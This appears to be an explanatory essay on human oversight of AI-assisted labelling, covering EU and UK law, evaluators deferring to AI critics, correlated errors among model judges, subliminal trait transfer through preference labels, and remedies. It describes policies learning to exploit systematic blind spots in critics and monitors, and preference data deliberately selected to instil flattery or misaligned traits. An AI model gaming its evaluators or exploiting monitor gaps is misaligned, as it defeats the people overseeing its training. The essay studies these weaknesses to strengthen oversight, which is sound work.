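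The test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is closer to the question of oversight. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. The Act also relaxed the old restriction on such decisions, so organisations may now make most of them as long as the people affected can contest them and get a human to intervene. "Meaningful" still needs a more specific definition. Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers rarely explain how they achieve meaningful human input, which the UK's data protection regulator had already asked for.

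Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which comes closest to the conditions for oversight, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as saying that overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily), interpret the output, override or disregard it, and intervene. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

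These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). EU lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Neither Article 14 nor the British law requires the human to catch a set share of errors, so an overseer who is able to override the system but never would could satisfy much of the wording.

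### If a person could check everything

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that human review of general-purpose AI makes sense for many tasks, including policing tasks such as summarising a case file or assessing a risk. To find an error in the AI's analysis, a reviewer has to already know the right analysis or work it out. A reviewer who already knows it doesn't need the AI, and one who works it out repeats the work the AI was supposed to save.

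The argument is strongest for long summaries, where the error may be something the AI left out. It is weaker where a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, as with the bug in line 14. It also fails to account for knowledge that people have and the AI lacks. The evaluator who knows that customers will be able to use a function starting next week can correct the critic's estimate without repeating its analysis.

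A developer can also answer that a person who could check everything doesn't need to. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 summaries, and a person redoes 300 of them, chosen at random, from the original files. If 30 of the AI's versions are wrong, its error rate is probably between about 7% and 14%. The person has learned whether the AI is fit for use by doing 3% of the work. In 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed a similar approach for AI research, in which companies record defects in randomly selected outputs and whether reviewers found them before or after the output went into use.

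Checking everything may not be good oversight. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Participants often checked every answer, which left about fifteen seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

But checking a sample measures how often the AI errs and leaves most individual errors uncorrected. That is tolerable for training labels, where the developer can fix the critic and relabel the batch. It is much less tolerable when one wrong summary leads a police supervisor to drop a report about a child in danger. For decisions like that, Relins and Birks are largely right, and careful review may save little labour.

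The sample of work that people check must also be random. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. If those 50 were drawn at random from all the agents' transcripts, they would very probably include an example of any fault that affected at least 6% of the transcripts. But AI systems flag, filter and summarise the transcripts before people see them, so even careful reading of the 50 gives no estimate of what the monitors missed.

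## When human labels mostly repeat the critic

A developer can relabel a bad batch of outputs once someone notices the problem. Until then, the labels go into training, where their errors affect outputs that no evaluator will ever read. In the running example, the ideal evaluator overrides the critic only when sure. Out of 100,000 of this evaluator's labels, 2,640 differ from the critic's verdicts. The evaluator is right about 1,920 of these and wrong about 720, and the full set of labels is 91.2% accurate. The developer could have got the other 97,360 labels from the critic alone.

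### What a reward model learns from rare corrections

A reward model learns how often evaluators gave each label to each kind of output it can recognise. Suppose the critic always misses one kind of security hole, and 1,000 of the outputs contain it. The evaluator corrects the critic on 192 of these and defers on the other 808. A reward model that recognises the hole will estimate that evaluators accept such code 80.8% of the time, against 99.2% for sound code that the critic approves. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, those are scores of 1.4 and 4.8. The policy therefore still gets a higher reward for avoiding the hole, even though evaluators usually accept it.

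This works only if the reward model can detect the hole. If it can't, the 192 corrections act as random objections to ordinary code and lower the scores of sound and flawed code alike.

Routine quality control can also remove the corrections, if a developer drops every label to which a model trained on the rest assigns a low probability. When 97.4% of labels repeat the critic, the improbable ones are mostly overrides. Dropping all 2,640 disputed outputs raises label accuracy from 91.2% to 91.7%, which would look like an improvement, but every remaining label would match the critic's.

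Majority voting has a similar effect. Suppose three such evaluators, whose errors are independent, label every output. The majority corrects the critic only when at least two of them are sure, which happens on 9.6% of the critic's errors, compared with 19.2% for one evaluator. The labels are then 90.9% accurate, slightly worse than one evaluator's. If the developer accepted any single override instead, the labels would correct 47% of the critic's errors and be 92.6% accurate. Voting works well when people judge for themselves, but here the evaluators who don't object are mostly deferring, so their votes repeat the critic's opinion.

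### Measuring what the human adds

The human's information is how much a developer can learn about the truth from the final label, once the developer already has the critic's verdict. Information theory measures it as a fall in uncertainty:

$$I(T; L \mid C) = H(T \mid C) - H(T \mid C, L)$$

Here $T$ is whether the output is actually flawed, $L$ is the final label, $C$ is the critic's verdict, and $H$ is the average uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. After the critic approves an output, the chance of a flaw is 10%, which leaves 0.469 bits. The table shows how much uncertainty different records remove.

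| What the developer stores | Accuracy | Information beyond the critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from an evaluator who always defers | 90% | 0 bits |
| Labels from an evaluator who overrides 2.6% at random | 87.9% | 0 bits |
| Labels from an evaluator who overrides only when sure | 91.2% | 0.045 bits |
| The evaluator's own first verdicts | 70% | 0.044 bits |
| First verdicts, each marked "sure" or "leaning" | 70% | 0.080 bits |

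An evaluator's unaided verdicts are only 70% accurate, but a developer who already has the critic's verdicts learns almost as much from them as from labels that are 91.2% accurate. The developer learns nearly twice as much from the unaided verdicts if they come with the evaluator's confidence. When evaluators lean towards "flawed" but then defer, the final label doesn't record that leaning, so the developer can't combine it with other evidence later.

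These amounts depend heavily on the evaluator and the critic making errors independently. If both are wrong about 60 outputs in 1,000 instead of 30, the first verdicts carry only 0.005 bits, about an eighth as much.

### How optimisation enlarges a shared blind spot

Because training favours whatever scores well, a flaw that the critic misses can become much more common. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs carry a flaw that the critic mistakes for quality, such as a confident reference to a document that doesn't exist. The developer draws 16 samples for each request and keeps the one with the best score. If any of the 16 carries the flaw, a flawed one wins:

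$$1 - 0.98^{16} = 27.6\%$$

If a human independently spots and rejects half of these flaws, 1% of samples carry a flaw that gets through, and the chance that at least one of 16 samples has such a flaw is $1 - 0.99^{16} = 14.9\%$.

The calculation assumes that each sample independently has the same chance of containing the flaw, and that the flaw raises a sample's score enough to beat every sound sample. It also assumes that somebody inspects the samples, or that earlier rejections have trained the reward model to recognise exactly the flaws the human can spot. If the flaw added nothing to the score, the winning sample would contain it only 2% of the time.

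| Samples per request | Flawed winner, nobody objects | Flawed winner, human rejects half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 92.4% |

The human's rejections help less as the developer optimises harder, and repeated training can have the same effect as drawing more samples. If the policy learned to reproduce its 16-sample winners exactly, and the developer selected the best of 16 again, a flawed output would win 99.4% of the time without the human and 70.9% of the time with a human who caught half of the flaws in both rounds. An evaluator who corrects only 19.2% of the critic's errors, like the ideal one in the running example, would reduce a flawed output's first-round chance of winning only from 27.6% to 22.9%.

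When McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, they warned that a policy could become dangerous if training optimises strongly against systematic flaws in human evaluation. They also cautioned that critics may add "new consistent biases" to labels, which raises the same problem because a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors but mostly not scattered ones.

Suppose one output in ten has a fault that the critic always approves, and the critic is right about everything else. Its labels are 90% accurate, and a reward model trained on them learns that the fault is fine. Suppose instead that the labels come from evaluators who are right 70% of the time, with errors scattered at random. Given enough of these labels, a reward model that can recognise the fault learns that evaluators reject it 70% of the time and accept sound work 70% of the time, so it ranks the two correctly. The less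 accurate labels therefore train a better reward model, which is another problem for the premise that accurate labels are the aim. In practice, people's errors aren't random either, since evaluators share habits such as a taste for a confident tone.

### Labels that look human

Annotators can unintentionally turn an AI's opinions into human labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online annotators. In the main part, annotators used a list of 20 themes to tag 200 quotations from New York community discussions about vaccines and health, with five people tagging each quotation. Some worked alone, and others saw themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested.

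Without help, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. Among annotators who saw its suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. When the screen highlighted the suggested themes in advance, all five annotators chose 38% of them, compared with 8% without help. A researcher who treats agreement between annotators as a sign of reliability would have thought the assisted labels much better. The help didn't save time, though annotators who had it also answered an extra question about each set of suggestions.

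Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels, using a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who measured a critic against labels made with its help would inflate its track record in the same way.

The themes are open to interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so some of the change may have come from people accepting themes they had overlooked. But the change would have led someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated to a different conclusion. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotations according to unaided annotators and to 19 according to those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text.

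Other workers use AI without telling the people who pay them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another.

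For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers in 2025–26 about crowd workers' use of AI. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers written by AI. They recognised these mostly by writing style and by workers finishing unusually fast. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. A choice between two answers has no writing style, so an evaluator who copies a model's preference is harder to catch than one who copies its prose.

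Some people who train commercial models do this too. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" of the thousands of workers had been caught. Internal instructions also barred the contractors' reviewers from using AI, including AI detection tools, which the instructions described as unreliable. The report relies on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is.

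The ban makes sense because a developer pays a contractor for the information the contractor adds. It could run a model itself for much less. But the rules allow an evaluator to follow the official critic every time, which adds no information either.

### When models judge models

If evaluators mostly repeat the critic, one model is in effect judging another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Nine models, working without an answer key, marked 39 other models' answers to difficult questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and those of a large Llama model, made by Meta,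 correct 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A critic that grades against its own answers will therefore accept many wrong answers because it made the same mistakes. It will also reject right answers to every question it gets wrong. A policy trained on these grades would lose reward on the questions that it gets right and the critic gets wrong.

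In both studies, the errors of more accurate models were more alike, so a better critic may also be a less independent one. This overlap affects training as well as marking. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the larger models gained more where the two had made different mistakes beforehand. This correlation weakened a good deal after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy, and something else may explain part of it. Still, it supports keeping some human labels, because Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped with a model's less than two models' errors overlapped with each other.

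### Traits that pass through labels

A critic's labels can also carry preferences unrelated to the task. Subliminal learning is when a model picks up a trait from data that contains no visible trace of it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model with no special preference wrote lists of numbers, and a judge that the researchers had instructed to love an animal, such as cats, rated them. For each request, the researchers labelled the list that the instruction made relatively more likely under the judge as preferred and the least favoured list as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs.

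The student became more likely to name the judge's animal as its favourite, though it had seen only its own lists of numbers and which list won. The effect was weak for pandas and clearer for cats and lions, and in some cases a second round of training strengthened it. Magistrali and colleagues used the same type of model as student and judge, and built the labels from the judge's internal probabilities, which isolate the hidden preference better than an ordinary verdict would.

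In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect when a judge's scores were used directly as the training signal. Judges with a favourite animal scored numbers or made-up words written by students, and the preference reached the student in 17 of 46 valid test conditions. Judges that scored made-up words tended to favour those sharing letters with their animal's name, which a person checking the scores one at a time would be unlikely to notice. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different animals.

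The models and the shifts were both small. The relative likelihood of two animals' names typically changed by several per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But when they repeated the work with judges biased towards rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those biases carried over to the students' answers.

A judge from another model family doesn't give complete protection. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a small model to select 25,000 pairs from a real preference dataset of about 740,000, aiming to encourage either flattery or misaligned behaviour. Training on these pairs strengthened the targeted trait more than training on a random selection did, both in the selecting model and in four unrelated ones. This shows that someone can change what a model learns by choosing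 which preferences to keep, though the selection was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. For almost every trained model, an auditing method recovered a description of the trait in at least one of three attempts, so developers may be able to look for such effects after training.

An evaluator who defers to the critic on 97% of outputs does little to break up patterns like these. Judging independently would add other errors, but those are unlikely to follow the same hidden pattern.

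### Open AI feedback

Some developers openly use AI to label outputs. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these choices. The original version used AI choices to make answers less harmful and human labels to make them more helpful.

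There is a good argument that having a model label outputs using a list of principles is more honest than collecting human labels that mostly repeat a critic. Reporting 100,000 human-reviewed labels implies that people checked 100,000 outputs, even if their review changed only 2,640 labels. A developer who says that a model applied the principles doesn't imply that people checked the outputs, and knows that any check on the model has to come from somewhere else. Outsiders can also read the principles and object to them.

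Using AI feedback openly also saves human time. If each of the 100,000 reviews takes ten minutes, the evaluators spend about 16,700 hours for a net gain of 1,200 correct labels, or nearly 14 hours per additional correct label. They could spend that time improving the principles or examining the critic.

But people who write a principle still have to check how the model applies it. A model may agree that code must not expose customers' data and still approve a function that does, and someone has to look at the function to find out. Even a few independent human labels can reveal such a failure. Suppose 2% of outputs contain the same fault and the critic approves them. A random 1,000 outputs would include about 20 with the fault, and evaluators who spotted half of those would report it about ten times in 167 hours of work. They would also raise many mistaken objections, so someone would have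 to sort through the reports. Ten reports of one fault would still be much easier to find than ten corrected labels scattered through a training set.

The reply therefore supports collecting independent labels on a small random sample, and most of the argument for honesty still holds. Having people review everything while they can see the critic's verdict costs far more and teaches the developer less.

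### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can record a first judgment before they see the critic's verdict, and the developer can store it separately from the final label. If the critic turns out to have been faulty for a month, the developer can discard its verdicts and still have a human opinion on every output from that month. Nobody can reconstruct those opinions later if they weren't recorded at the time. But evaluators have to read each output in full without help, which uses up most of the time the critic was meant to save. Doing this for a random 5% of the 100,000 outputs would take about 830 hours.

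An unassisted audit set is a set of outputs that people label without AI help. It is used to test the critic and never to train it. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting an AI judge's error rates against known answers for each model it grades, since a judge that is accurate about one model may be too generous to another. The audit set has to be new for each version of the policy, because training changes the kinds of mistakes the policy makes.

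Ordinary evaluators make a poor audit team if they are right only 70% of the time. In the running example, they would agree with the critic on 66% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the developer can work back from an agreement rate $a$ to the critic's accuracy:

$$\text{critic's accuracy} = \frac{a - 0.3}{0.4}$$

An agreement rate of 66% correctly puts the critic's accuracy at 90%. But with 1,000 audited outputs, chance could move that estimate by about seven points either way. If the evaluators and the critic tend to be wrong about the same outputs, they might agree 72% of the time, and the formula would give an impossible 105%. Experts cost more per label, but they give a usable estimate from far fewer outputs.

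The developer could also give disagreements with the critic more weight in training. In the security-hole example, evaluators reject the hole in 192 labels and accept it in 808. If each disagreement counts five times, the reward model learns a 54% rejection rate for the hole, while the rate for sound code rises only from 0.8% to 3.9%. But the weighting also amplifies whatever evaluators are confidently wrong about. If they mistakenly reject a safe but unfamiliar way of writing code one time in five, the fivefold weight teaches the policy to avoid it.

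A careless or hostile evaluator also gains influence. One contractor told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Where the critic is right, most of that contractor's labels would be overrides, and each override would count five times. Having experts review the overrides first avoids both problems. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 2,640 overrides would take 440 hours. If the experts made no mistakes, the labels would be 91.9% accurate.

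Finally, the developer can mark each label with who decided it: the critic alone, an evaluator who saw the critic's verdict, or an evaluator working unaided. This takes almost no effort and lets the developer find every affected label when a critic proves faulty, or test whether the human labels change what the policy learns. Researchers don't do it consistently. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had found AI-written answers in their data. Of these, 57% had excluded the answers, 27% had kept them with a warning label, and 14% had kept them with no special treatment, with some doing more than one of these.

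The marks may be inaccurate, because contractors who lose their jobs for using AI have a strong reason to mark a copied answer as their own. The evaluation software can record when the critic's verdict appeared on the screen, how long the evaluator spent and whether they opened the code, but it can't record whether they asked a chatbot on their phone. A developer who wants accurate marks could pay the same for a label marked "followed the critic" as for one marked "checked it myself", so that evaluators don't lose money by admitting they deferred.
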